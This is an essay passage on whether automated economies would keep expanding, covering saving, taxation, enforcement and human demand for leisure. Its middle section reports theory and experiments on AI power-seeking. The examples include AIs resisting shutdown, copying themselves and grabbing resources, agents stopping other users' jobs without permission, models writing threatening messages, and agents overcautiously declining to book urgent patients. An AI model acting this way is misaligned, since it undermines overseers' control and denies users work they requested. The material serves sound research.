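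Hanson assumed that colonists differ in what they want, that each colony decides for itself, and that the process has run long enough for the fastest to take the lead. He also assumed that a star belongs to whoever gets there first. Slow colonists therefore find nothing left to claim, whereas the country that saves less in the two-country example at least keeps what it has. The same could happen inside the solar system if the first arrivals took Mercury and the best orbits.

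In the two cases Hanson could work out, selection among competing colonists favours those that wait to launch seeds until growth at home has slowed. That fits with an economy expanding around its own star first.

Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a study of how fast a species could settle the universe, points out that colonists in Hanson's model travel short distances, so many generations separate the first star settled from the last. If probes instead flew very long distances before copying themselves, there would be few generations and much less opportunity for the fastest strategy to win.

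In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that play, art, love and perhaps consciousness itself might bring no competitive advantage in the future, so that beings who do nothing but work would displace those who enjoy their lives. The result could be a technologically advanced civilisation with nobody in it to benefit. He thought preventing this might require a "singleton", a single power able to set the rules for everyone.

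But selection favours people who reinvest, whatever their reasons. Someone who wants concerts or gardens can reinvest as much as someone who wants only growth, then switch once there is nothing left to gain from growing, like the planner in the turnpike theorem. A probe could carry instructions to create happy lives after the competition ended, with almost no added mass. This strategy requires great self-control, which people often lack but programmers might build into machines. It also fails if the competition never ends, because whoever switches first will fall behind.

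### How much selection could happen before growth ends

The Sun's output allows only about 44 doublings, which limits how far ownership can shift through reinvestment. If an owner consumes a fraction f of their returns and everyone else reinvests everything, then after the economy has doubled n times the owner has kept

2^(−fn)

of their original share.

| Fraction of returns consumed | Original share kept after 10 doublings | After 44 doublings |
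|---|---|---|
| 3% | 81% | 40% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% | one four-millionth |

If the economy doubles every year, consuming 2 percent of wealth a year uses up only about 3 percent of returns. The economy would reach the Sun's limit in 44 years, not much longer than the 35 years it takes for this consumption to halve an owner's share, so selection would have little time to take effect. The owner in the earlier example would still have 40 percent of their original share at that point, and would own about seven trillion times as many machines as at the start.

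In a slower economy with a 3 percent return, consuming 2 percent of wealth a year uses up two-thirds of the return. Reaching the Sun's limit then takes about a thousand years, by which time the owner has less than one five-hundred-millionth of their original share. Very fast growth would let owners who consume modestly keep much more of their share, but those who consume half their returns would still lose most of theirs. In Binder's calculation, people following the Ramsey rule consume nearly half their returns.

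Critics have also questioned whether growth would continue as people lost influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit's group, all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If weakening institutions could no longer enforce contracts or protect power stations, the savers' returns might fall long before they owned everything.

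### Taxes and the security of property

The owners who save the most can win only if everyone else lets them keep their gains. By the time a few savers own 98 percent of the machines, the others have a strong motive to tax or seize those machines. Whether they could depends on who controls the government and its robots.

Trammell and Patel think a steep tax on large fortunes would be essential to contain inequality. A flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, would slow the concentration of capital, but a few owners would still end up with all of it. Taxing land and other natural resources would not be enough, since these now earn only about 5 percent of income. They also suggest a minimum spending rate, like the one foundations must meet, which would amount to a 100 percent tax on saving above some level. This would directly stop the fortunes of the most determined savers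 from outgrowing everyone else's.

But capital can leave a country that taxes it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes, so the investor puts all new money into the other. If the capital earns 5 percent a year, the lower-tax country will have twice as much of it as the first after about a decade. At a return of 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Automated factories would not need a skilled local workforce, so they could move to almost any country, or to the ocean or space. Tax havens today stay small because they have few people, but one with a robot workforce might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

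*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) suggests what one country could do. In its most extreme case, payments to the owners of AI approach half of output, and a country that doesn't tax those payments comes close to insolvency. If the country adopts a full set of taxes and puts the proceeds into a state-owned investment fund, it stays solvent and keeps foreign ownership below 60 percent. Such a fund changes who owns the machines, but it doesn't necessarily slow their growth, because a government that reinvests everything its fund earns is itself one of the determined savers.

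A member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team commented on Trammell and Patel's essay that property would not protect human savers anyway. The commenter argued that fast technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know better than people which kinds to buy, so the human share would fall to roughly zero. The commenter also rejected Trammell and Patel's suggestion that ordinary people might keep some political power because they could still cause great damage, for example with biological weapons, since such weapons threaten people much more than a state that runs on machines. This is a fair criticism of relying on threats. The claim about capital is less convincing, because human owners could rely on AI advisers too, provided the advisers were loyal.

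### Whether an agreement to stop could last

Binder thinks restraint would fail. If one American state banned the robots, they would move to another state. If the United States gave them up, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation would never go away. Binder concludes that "someone would say yes". A two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and military strength depends on production.

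How much a country gains by cheating depends on how long it can hide it. Suppose two equal countries agree to stop growing and one secretly resumes, doubling every year. If the other notices after six months and immediately follows, the cheating country stays 41 percent larger. If the other takes two years to notice, the cheating country stays four times as large. An agreement between countries that can inspect each other's factories and power stations is therefore much more stable than one based on trust. Trammell sees a slim hope that AI could help by detecting violations sooner and making threats of punishment credible.

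Binder's argument also assumes that other countries could not stop one that chose to keep expanding. A dominant state or coalition would not need everyone's consent to enforce a limit. If it had a thousand times the industrial capacity of a violator and stopped expanding its own industry, the violator would need ten doublings to catch up, which would take ten years at one doubling a year. That is long enough to notice a construction programme and blockade or destroy it. If the doubling time were a month, the enforcer would have only ten months. It could gain more time by continuing to expand, but then the limit would not apply to its own industry.

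The compounding that rewards cheats could also create such an enforcer. A country with an early lead could soon outproduce all its rivals combined, and might use that position either to impose limits or to keep growing. Binder warns that governments with automated industry would no longer depend on their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, so a few rulers could make the decision. Selection among many competitors would then matter much less than what those rulers wanted.

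Hanson (2008) also thinks the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. For any power that wanted to set limits, that era would probably end when the first colonists left for other stars. Enforcement is much harder beyond the solar system than within it, where light takes only hours to travel between planets and large industries give off detectable heat. In a mailing-list exchange in March 1998, Hanson explained that the frontier already moves at the highest speed colonists can sustain, so the effort needed to catch anyone who slips ahead of it rises roughly exponentially with their lead.

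## Whether AI systems would seek more resources than their tasks need

An agreement between governments to limit growth would work only if the AI systems running the factories respected it. Those systems might keep acquiring machines and energy even when no owner wanted more and no rival threatened them. This could happen without anyone programming them to value growth. More resources help with nearly any task, so an AI could pursue them as an instrumental goal, which is a goal sought because it helps achieve another.

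The theory behind this worry is about ideal decision-makers. Experiments on actual AI models are small and recent, and in several of them the models used fewer resources than they could have.

### Why more resources help with almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, that space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals, and that an AI has no built-in reason to avoid harming others to get them. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that it would try to stay switched on, because it can't play if someone unplugs it, and that it would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

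He also expected advanced AI systems to become consistent in what they want, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. A system that could edit its own software would remove such flaws, and would end up acting as if it were maximising a single measure of value, called a utility function. But a consistent AI need not want many resources. For example, it could want only to keep a building at 20°C, which would require a heater and perhaps a spare.

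*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so even the original argument allows that designers could prevent them.

In 2012 Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue certain aims because those aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He thought this could happen without competition. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build defences, keep backups and run larger computers for planning. Each addition would bring less benefit than the last, but it would also take less effort, because one self-copying probe could produce all the others.

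Bostrom also recognised that an AI may do better to leave extra resources alone if it cannot easily acquire them or lacks the technology to use them. These exceptions are least likely to apply in an economy that can double every year.

### A factory that needs exactly a million paperclips

An AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible can always use another factory. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that giving the AI a fixed target might not stop it from seeking more resources. An AI that has made exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain of it, because it may have miscounted or its memory may be faulty. If it has no other goal, checking again is always slightly better than stopping, and better checks may take more sensors, computers and power.

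How far the AI would go depends on what the checking costs. Suppose it values success at 1 and failure at 0, and corrects any mistake it finds. After the first count there is a 1 percent chance of an undetected mistake, and each doubling of the checking equipment halves that chance. The nth doubling then raises the chance of success by

0.01 / 2ⁿ

The first seven doublings remove 99 percent of the doubt. The forty-fourth adds only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. A person wouldn't bother with a gain that small, but it is still greater than zero, so if checking has no downside, the AI never has a reason to stop.

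Now suppose that each doubling carries a one-in-a-million risk of ruining the whole batch, perhaps because alarmed neighbours wreck the factory. The expected loss from the fourteenth doubling would exceed the expected gain, so the AI should stop after 13. Having other work to do also gives a reason to stop. A human manager stops recounting one order because the next is waiting, and an AI that had to produce a million paperclips every year would have reason not to endanger next year's batch to reduce a tiny doubt about this year's.

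So the argument requires an AI with one goal and nothing to lose by pursuing certainty. Bostrom himself made exceptions for an AI with a special kind of motivation, or one whose goal also penalises plans with very wide effects. Still, stopping at 13 doublings isn't very reassuring, because by then the AI has 8,000 times its original checking equipment. An AI that could outwit the neighbours would also face less risk and continue for longer.

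### Why most goals favour keeping options open

A finite goal can also take a lot of resources to achieve. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an AI that turned the whole planet into computers to prove a single mathematical conjecture. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) mention this example and the opposing view that such fears merely project human traits onto machines. They tried to clarify the dispute with a mathematical proof.

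They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the actions that lead from one to another, and a reward for being in each situation. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as possible.

For example, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where it must stay. The right door leads to a hall, from which it can choose either of two rooms and must then stay there. If each room gets a random reward, the best of the three rooms is on the right two times out of three. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward should therefore go right under most sets of rewards, even though it doesn't value the hall itself.

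Turner and colleagues proved that in any environment with the right symmetry, most reward functions favour the choice that keeps more options open. The symmetry roughly means that one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers, and more. Many environments in which someone can switch the agent off have this structure. Being switched off leaves the agent no further options, so most reward functions in these environments favour staying on.

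They measured the power an agent has in a given situation by how well it could do from there, on average, over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent can choose among n rooms, its power is

n / (n + 1)

That gives 0.50 for one room, 0.67 for two, 0.90 for nine and 0.99 for ninety-nine. Each extra room helps in this example, but after the first few it helps very little. An agent that lost some reward for each room it added would soon stop adding them, even though most reward functions would favour more rooms if there were no such loss. We therefore cannot tell from the theorem how much of the solar system an AI would think worth acquiring.

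The result also doesn't show that trained AI systems seek power. It treats reward functions as if they were drawn at random, whereas developers choose theirs. If an AI gets its highest reward for switching itself off when a job is done, its optimal policy is to do so. Training also produces policies that scored well enough on the training examples but need not be optimal anywhere else, and the finished system need not treat its training reward as a goal. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

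The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the same question with decision theory and came to a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow argues that if an AI's desires are random, we should not consider it more likely than not that the AI will choose to promote its own survival or acquire resources. Gallow does find a tendency for the AI to preserve its own desires, and another to make choices that leave more choices open later. The second tendency is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. The disagreement is over whether acquiring resources generally keeps options open. One critic objected that Gallow's models contain no actions like those on Bostrom's list, so the models can't be used to show that an AI would avoid such actions.

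Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Until the milk arrives, it would gain nothing by improving its mind or taking over the Earth's resources, because that would delay the delivery. Afterward, it might seek more resources to check that it had really delivered the milk.

Random desires are a poor guide to how AI systems would behave in an industrial economy, because people would give those systems goals such as supplying steel or electricity. More mines and power plants would clearly help with such goals. It matters more whether a goal has a stopping point and whether the AI keeps to it.

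### Whether an AI would avoid creating a stronger one

Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) gives an economic reason why an AI might restrain itself. Gans starts with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In that economy, an AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources takes them all. Gans then asks how the AI would become that strong.

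He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in accumulating power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem as the people who built it, because the specialist would be stronger, have different aims and seek more resources than the paperclip AI owns. The specialist would take everything, and paperclip production would stop. An AI clever enough to foresee this would leave the specialist switched off. It would still switch on research specialists, for example to find ways of making paperclips from wood, because they could not seize its resources.

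The paperclip AI might tell the specialist to hand over its gains and then stop. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be sure it had enough power, just as Bostrom's AI could never be sure of its count.

Gans's argument is weakest where it assumes that an AI can improve only by creating something with a different goal. An AI might instead give itself more computers or run more copies of itself. Developers already run many copies of the same model side by side, which makes the assumption harder to accept. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can keep its original goal while it improves, and he leaves the question of whether it can to AI researchers.

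Even if Gans is right that an AI could not seize people's resources, it could still grow by trading for them. For example, it could sell paperclips, buy a mine with the proceeds and keep reinvesting for as long as people were willing to sell.

### Goals with a stopping point

Changing the wording of a goal can greatly change how many resources an AI could use. The table shows what extra resources could add once the paperclips exist, if the AI follows the instruction literally and cares about nothing else.

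| Instruction | Use for extra resources |
|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | More paperclips, without limit |
| At least a million | Spares and further checks, in case some are faulty |
| Exactly a million | Further checks |
| Exactly a million by Friday | None after Friday, but possibly a great deal before it |
| A 99 percent chance of a million by Friday | None, once the plan reaches 99 percent |

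If an AI has to finish a task by Friday, it has no reason to keep checking its work after that, because nothing it does on Saturday can change what existed on Friday. An instruction to finish "as soon as possible" doesn't have this effect because it sets no end point. A deadline also gives the AI less time to build anything large, though a system that could double its equipment in a few days might still build a lot.

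The last instruction in the table is to settle for a plan that is good enough. An AI following it could choose a modest plan but would not have to. Renting one machine might give a 99 percent chance of success, but buying the entire steel industry might too, and under this instruction the AI has no reason to prefer renting.

Designers could penalize an AI for the resources its plan uses. In the checking example, suppose the AI loses a millionth of the value of success for every additional unit of checking equipment, where one unit is the amount it began with. Each doubling then carries twice the penalty of the one before and adds half as much certainty, so the AI stops after seven doublings, compared with 13 when each doubling carried a fixed risk of one in a million. If the penalty is a thousand times higher, it stops after two.

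Deciding what to penalize is hard. An AI penalized only for its own equipment could hire a contractor to build the rest. Penalizing all effects on the world would also discourage useful ones, such as curing a disease. Developers also can't be sure that a system has learned the goal they intended, and a small error in the goal could become a large one when a capable system pursues it hard. These problems apply to any goal. A modest goal that the AI learns slightly wrong may do less harm than an unlimited one, but only if training preserves the part that makes it modest.

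An AI's goal could also be to keep something within a range, as a body does with its temperature and blood sugar. Too much would then be as bad as too little, so the AI would have a reason to stop acquiring more even if more cost nothing. Diminishing returns are weaker protection, because an AI may keep acquiring something that is worth less and less to it, like an investor who follows the Ramsey rule.

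### Models that had to keep quantities steady

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could stick to goals like these. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in 100-step, text-only simulations. Each model played each simulation ten times. At every step, the model saw the full history of its choices and rewards and answered with one or two numbers.

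In the simplest test of balance, each of the two models had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both mostly managed this. When they had to manage two quantities at once, both sometimes pushed one far past its target, often after dozens of sensible steps.

In the most extreme example the two researchers give, GPT-4o mini consumed larger and larger amounts until it took 325 units in a single step, when the quantity was already nearly 11,000 above its target of 100. The model earned one point for each unit it consumed. Whenever the quantity was more than ten units off target, the model also lost ten points per step for each unit of the difference. In that step, it therefore earned 325 points for consumption and lost more than 100,000 for missing the target.

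Instrumental convergence can't explain GPT-4o mini's behaviour, because the behaviour lost it points. The runaway AI in the paperclip story behaves similarly, but it expands because expansion serves its goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own recent answers, or defaulting to maximising when they were unsure. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

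Another test involved two goods with diminishing returns. The model could harvest ten units per step, divided between the goods however it liked, and it lost points if the totals became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first good from the eleventh step onwards. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154, when it could have had 615 of each. By the reward formula, it earned about 254 points from harvesting out of a possible 337, and the penalty for imbalance in the last step alone was 460. Adding a sentence to the prompt explaining that balance was rewarded improved results but didn't prevent every failure. However, the model never took more than its ten units, so its fault was neglecting one goal in favour of the other rather than seeking more resources overall.

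In the last test, the models harvested potatoes from a field that regrew faster when they left more in it. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many, and GPT-4o mini too few. At the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was taking two, three and four potatoes in rotation from a full field of 20, although the regrowth formula would have allowed it to take five every time and keep the field full.

The prompts told the models to maximise ("optimise for the best rewards"), but the score punished excess. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether models seek resources unprompted. They are better evidence that a model can understand a limited goal, follow it for a while and then stop following it. How often this happens is unclear, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose illustrated the failures but did not report rates. Both models are also far weaker than current ones, which may do much better.

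Tests in which models run shops are closer to ordinary economic life, but they have the same limitation. Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business and scores it on the wealth it accumulates. Pihlakas and Kuriakose cite this work as showing that models lose coherence on long tasks and may write increasingly threatening messages when things go badly. Anthropic's Project Vend gave a Claude model a real shop in the company's office, again with instructions to make a profit. Because a model that accumulates money in these tests is doing what it was asked to do, the tests can show how competently or ruthlessly it runs a shop, but not whether it would try to expand the business without being told to make a profit.

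### Agents that share a limited supply

Researchers have also studied groups of AI agents that share a resource. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of models drew on a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake, and most of the models tested exhausted it. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, point out that the agents in GovSim played a scored game, whereas AI agents increasingly work for real people with different needs. They built 77 scenarios around such work and ran them with up to five recent models.

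In the most relevant scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of computing jobs to run overnight. The agents shared a budget too small for all the jobs. In one case, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the small chunks of text that providers count to measure AI use), but the budget was 100 million. The researchers explained how urgent their jobs were, and nobody told the agents to get as much of the budget as they could. The table compares the value of the completed work with the best possible result.

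| Who handled the requests | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| An agent for each user, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| An agent for each user, unable to exchange messages | 7% | 2% |

Many of the agents did nothing. If each had simply taken all it could, we would expect them to have competed for the budget instead. As groups of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, it fell from 82 to 25 percent. Groups also lost value by using tokens on jobs they never finished.

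Some agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. This was the closest behavior in these experiments to unprompted resource-seeking, and the differences between models suggest that it depends on how developers train them. But the agents were trying to finish work that their users had requested. Runs with this interference also usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so some of the interference probably moved tokens to more important jobs.

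Adding an agent to lead the group improved results at every group size. The researchers told this leader to maximise value by the end of the night, but on behalf of the whole group and within a fixed budget.

Agents also took too little in a simulated clinic, where booking an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list or advice instead, and Opus 5 agents often booked a later day. When Paliskara and colleagues added instructions, including one to insist on a same-day visit, the success rate for Opus 5 rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The agents' caution was therefore easy to change, which is useful in a clinic but makes caution a less reliable restraint on an economy.

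In a simpler experiment, groups of AI agents left capacity idle despite evidence that it was available. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. One server failed and later recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. In a controlled version, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna made 1,152 decisions without being told how the server might recover, and no agent tried the recovered server.

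The researchers then explained that the server could recover, and showed nine remaining Haiku agents a record of a successful request. All nine chose the recovered server. It could handle six jobs and the other could handle two, so the number of completed jobs was

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

where m agents choose the recovered server and b choose the other. With m = 9 and b = 0, the group completed six jobs when it could have completed eight. All five models in the study left some capacity unused in this way. For two of them, giving each agent a different number, with no instruction about how to use it, spread their choices out and increased the number of completed jobs.

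Ezaki and colleagues told each agent only to complete its own job. Capacity went unused because the agents failed to coordinate, not because they had enough. Agents also left the simulation once their jobs were done, so they had no chance to collect more than they needed. In the overnight computing test, the users wanted more than the budget could supply, so an agent that took a large share could have been trying to do its job.

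### How an industrial economy would differ

A direct test would give an AI a finite order, far more money than the order requires and no reward for producing extra. The AI could buy equipment that makes more equipment, and the researchers would see whether it returned the surplus money. None of the experiments above combined these conditions. They also lasted for a limited number of steps, whereas an AI running an industry might make decisions for decades and could influence its inspectors.

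Real owners might not give their AI systems finite goals. A company that tells its AI to maximise profit is asking it to expand wherever expansion is profitable, and competition may favour such companies over those that ask for less. The AI would then expand the economy just by obeying. Most of the tests are more informative about this possibility than about hidden drives, because they show how well models carry out the goals people give them.

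Rare failures would also matter much more in an economy that can copy itself. Suppose one automated factory in a thousand grows past its limit and doubles in size every year, while the others stay the same size. After ten years, unless someone had shut them down, the runaway factories would be slightly larger than all the others combined. An experiment with ten runs would miss a one-in-a-thousand failure 99 times out of 100.

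## What people do and say they want as they grow richer

An obedient AI system would expand an economy only as far as its owners asked. Nobody has yet owned a factory that copies itself, so there is no direct evidence of how much such owners would ask for. But people in rich countries are already many times richer than their ancestors, and there are good records of what they did with the gains. Keynes expected them to lose interest in getting richer and to work about fifteen hours a week by 2030, and that date is now close enough to check his prediction.

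### Working hours since 1870

In *The times they are not changin'* (2007), the economic historians Huberman and Minns estimated annual working hours in 14 countries. The average fell from 3,131 hours per worker in 1870 to 1,627 in 2000, or from about 60 hours a week to 31, averaged over all 52 weeks. The last column of the table adds more recent OECD figures from *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), compiled by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute.

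| Country | 1870 | 1929 | 2000 | Change, 2000 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,257 | 1,653 | −1% |
| France | 3,168 | 2,198 | 1,443 | −3% |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,128 | 1,463 | −9% |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,316 | 1,878 | −4% |

Keynes's fifteen-hour week, worked all year round, comes to 780 hours a year. Between 1929 and 2000, working hours fell about 41 percent of the way to that figure in Britain, 49 percent in Germany and 29 percent in the United States. These percentages slightly overstate the fall, because the early figures cover full-time production workers, while those since 1950 cover everyone with a job, including the growing number of people who work part-time.

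The decline in working hours has also slowed. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, put the long-run fall at a little below 0.5 percent a year, a rate that would have cut hours by about a tenth between 2000 and 2024. Hours fell slightly more than that in Japan and slightly less in Germany, but hardly changed in Britain. The British average was 1,512 hours in 2024 on the OECD's measure. If it started falling by 0.5 percent a year again, it would take about 130 years to reach 780, or 15 hours a week.

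Boppart and Krusell point out that hours per American worker have kept falling since the Second World War. Hours per American adult have shown no downward trend, but only because a much larger share of adults took jobs. That flat trend has long made the United States look like an exception, and it is why many economic models hold hours constant as people get richer. Longer schooling doesn't explain the earlier decline in hours, since the average American's time in school rose by less than two hours a week between 1900 and 2005. Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was right that hours would fall but badly wrong about how much.

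### How much of the gain people took as free time

Higher pay pulls people in two directions. They can afford more time off, which economists call the income effect, but each hour off also costs them more in lost pay, which is the substitution effect. Hours have fallen because the income effect has been slightly stronger. Boppart and Krusell worked out what people's preferences must be like if hours fall at a constant rate while consumption grows at a constant rate. When productivity, meaning output per hour of work, rises by a factor of γ,

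hours change by a factor of γ^(−ν)

consumption changes by a factor of γ^(1−ν)

Here ν is the share of a productivity gain that people take as free time, measured in logarithms so that the shares for free time and goods add up to 1. If people already had nearly all the goods they wanted, ν would be close to 1, because they would use higher productivity to make the same things in less time. If productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year while working hours fall by 0.5 percent, ν is about 0.2.

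Comparing poor countries with rich ones gives a similar result. For *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016) collected household surveys from 80 countries and concentrated on the 48 with the most comparable data. Adults, including those without jobs, work an average of 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of countries and 18.9 in the richest third. About three-quarters of the difference is due to a smaller share of adults working in rich countries. Across all 48 countries, hours fall by about 0.15 percent for each 1 percent rise in output per hour, so ν is about 0.15. Rich countries also have higher taxes, which discourage work, but *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* attributes most of the difference in hours to the income effect.

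Keynes's forecast implies a much larger share, with ν roughly 0.4. He expected living standards to rise by a factor of four to eight while the working week fell to 15 hours, from about 47 for a full-time British worker in 1929. For both to happen, output per hour would have had to rise by a factor of 12.5 to 25.

| Basis | Share taken as free time (ν) | Rise in productivity needed to halve hours | Rise in consumption by then |
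|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes's forecast | 0.4 | 6 times | 3 times |
| Long-run trend in hours | 0.2 | 32 times | 16 times |
| Poor and rich countries compared | 0.15 | 100 times | 50 times |

So people have taken something like 15 to 20 percent of their gains as free time and the rest as goods and services. They clearly value leisure, but they don't behave as if they were close to having everything they want. (Much of the extra consumption is health care, education and other services, so it isn't all physical output.)

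In most of the countries that Bick and colleagues studied, people with higher wages work fewer hours. But in the richest countries they work as much as everyone else, and in the United States they work more. Well-paid Americans used to work shorter hours than badly paid ones.

### Why Europeans work less than Americans

In 2024, workers averaged 1,796 hours in the United States and 1,331 in Germany. OECD's *Hours worked* warns against comparing levels between countries because their sources differ, but other data also show a large gap. Economists have attributed it to Europe's high taxes and strong unions, and to American pay inequality, which rewards people who work long hours to get ahead. In most of these explanations, the gap opened in the 1970s.

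Huberman and Minns found that the gap in working hours between Europe and America had been developing for a century before that. In 1870 Europeans worked longer hours than Americans on average, but their hours then fell faster. They also had more days off from the start. In 1900 American workers had 5 days of holidays and vacation a year and Germans had 18. By 2000 Americans had 20 and Germans had 42.5, and the extra days accounted for almost half the difference in annual hours between the two countries.

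Politics was part of the reason. European hours fell faster where more men could vote. Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893 and then passed a series of laws shortening the working week. American unions largely gave up on shorter hours after the Second World War, as their members rushed to buy consumer goods. Inequality may have encouraged this, if people work longer to keep up with what the rich consume. Some of the gap remains unexplained even after Huberman and Minns allow for wages, voting and inequality.

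Countries with similar technology have made quite different choices between goods and free time, and individuals did not make those choices alone. Someone who would like a four-day week may not find an employer who offers one. Free time is also worth more when family and friends have the same days off, and a law can arrange that more easily than individuals can.

Governments can also push people to work more. According to Fortune (2025), the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in May 2025 that Germans must "work more again and, above all, more efficiently" to stay prosperous. That argument depends on output needing human work. If robots did the work, a government worried about growth would have no reason to object to long holidays, though it might object to people spending too much of their income.

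### What lottery winners do

A pay rise makes time off easier to afford, but it also increases the pay people give up for each hour off, so wage data can't easily show how much people would like to work if money mattered less. Lottery data can, because winners get richer while their hourly pay stays the same.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 working-age players of three Swedish lotteries. They compared people who had the same chance of winning, such as subscribers with the same number of tickets in the same draw. Winners cut their annual earnings by about 1.1 percent of the prize, mostly by working fewer hours, and the effect lasted more than ten years. A prize of $140,000 lowered earnings by about $1,500 a year, or 5.5 percent of average annual earnings. Over a lifetime, a 20-year-old winner gives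 up earnings worth about 17 percent of the prize, and a 60-year-old about 4 percent.

Americans respond more strongly. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to compare people who had won a lottery with people who would win one later. Their main sample was 90,731 winners of at least $30,000. For each extra $100 of wealth, households cut their earnings by about $2.30 a year. When Golosov and colleagues spread the winnings over the years in which people used them, they found that each dollar of this unearned income reduced earnings by about 50 cents. Lower earnings also meant 10 cents less tax, so people had 60 cents more to spend.

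Americans used about half of a lottery windfall to work less, but took only a small part of their productivity gains as time off. This is because higher productivity raises the pay a person gives up by taking an hour off, and a lottery prize doesn't. Households in the top quarter of incomes cut their earnings by $3.10 for each $100 of extra wealth, compared with $1.30 in the bottom quarter. Part of that difference arises because well-paid people give up more pay for each hour off. Still, the top quarter used more of each unearned dollar to work less than to buy more, which suggests that well-paid Americans work long hours more because of their high pay than because they love work or have an unusual appetite for goods.

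In a fully automated economy, people would be much like the lottery winners, with an income that did not depend on their work. They would probably take a lot of free time. But they would not have to give up any goods for it, so the lotteries can't show how they would divide their income between consuming and investing. American winners saved most of their money at first, as economists expect of people who plan to spend it gradually over the rest of their lives.

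The prizes were also small compared with the wealth that Binder's calculations imply. The median American win was worth about $1,900 a year after tax, and only about one in ten raised wealth by more than $200,000. Winning also makes people richer relative to their neighbours, which would not happen if everyone became rich together.

### Energy use and protected land

A Dyson sphere would require people to keep wanting more energy, but they can stop even while they want more of other things. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each, counting fuel for transport, heating and industry. That is about a fifth less than at the 1970s peak, though average income has more than doubled since then. Cars, appliances and buildings became more efficient, and people spent more of their money on services. Some of the fall is misleading, because other countries now use energy to make many of the goods Americans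 buy.

The world average is about 2.5 kilowatts per person, so giving everyone an American's energy use would slightly less than quadruple the total, which is about two doublings. Earlier sections estimated more than three doublings for a wealthy American's standard of living, on the assumption that energy use rises in step with output. That assumption would have overstated how much energy Americans needed to get richer, at least over the last fifty years.

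But fifty years is a short time, and energy use per person had grown for more than a century before that. The plateau also began when oil prices jumped. If machines made energy much cheaper, people might use it in ways nobody can afford now, as happened when light became cheaper.

Demand for amenities is harder to measure because people rarely buy them separately. They pay for a quiet street through the price of a house, and for a national park through their taxes. Governments now protect about 17 percent of the world's land, and in 2022 they agreed to aim for 30 percent by 2030. People have already chosen to limit physical expansion in this way, but they have given up little so far, because much of the protected land is high, dry or remote and nobody had a more profitable use for it. If robots could build mines and solar farms almost anywhere, protecting that land would mean giving up more.

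Spending on parks is a poor guide to what people would give up for them, because it leaves out the mine, dam or town that might have stood on the land. The United States spends about $3 billion a year on its national park service, or roughly one hundredth of 1 percent of GDP, and the parks received more than 300 million visits in 2024. Unlike choosing to work less, keeping a valley empty takes a collective decision, because everyone has to stay out of it.

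### How much money people say they want

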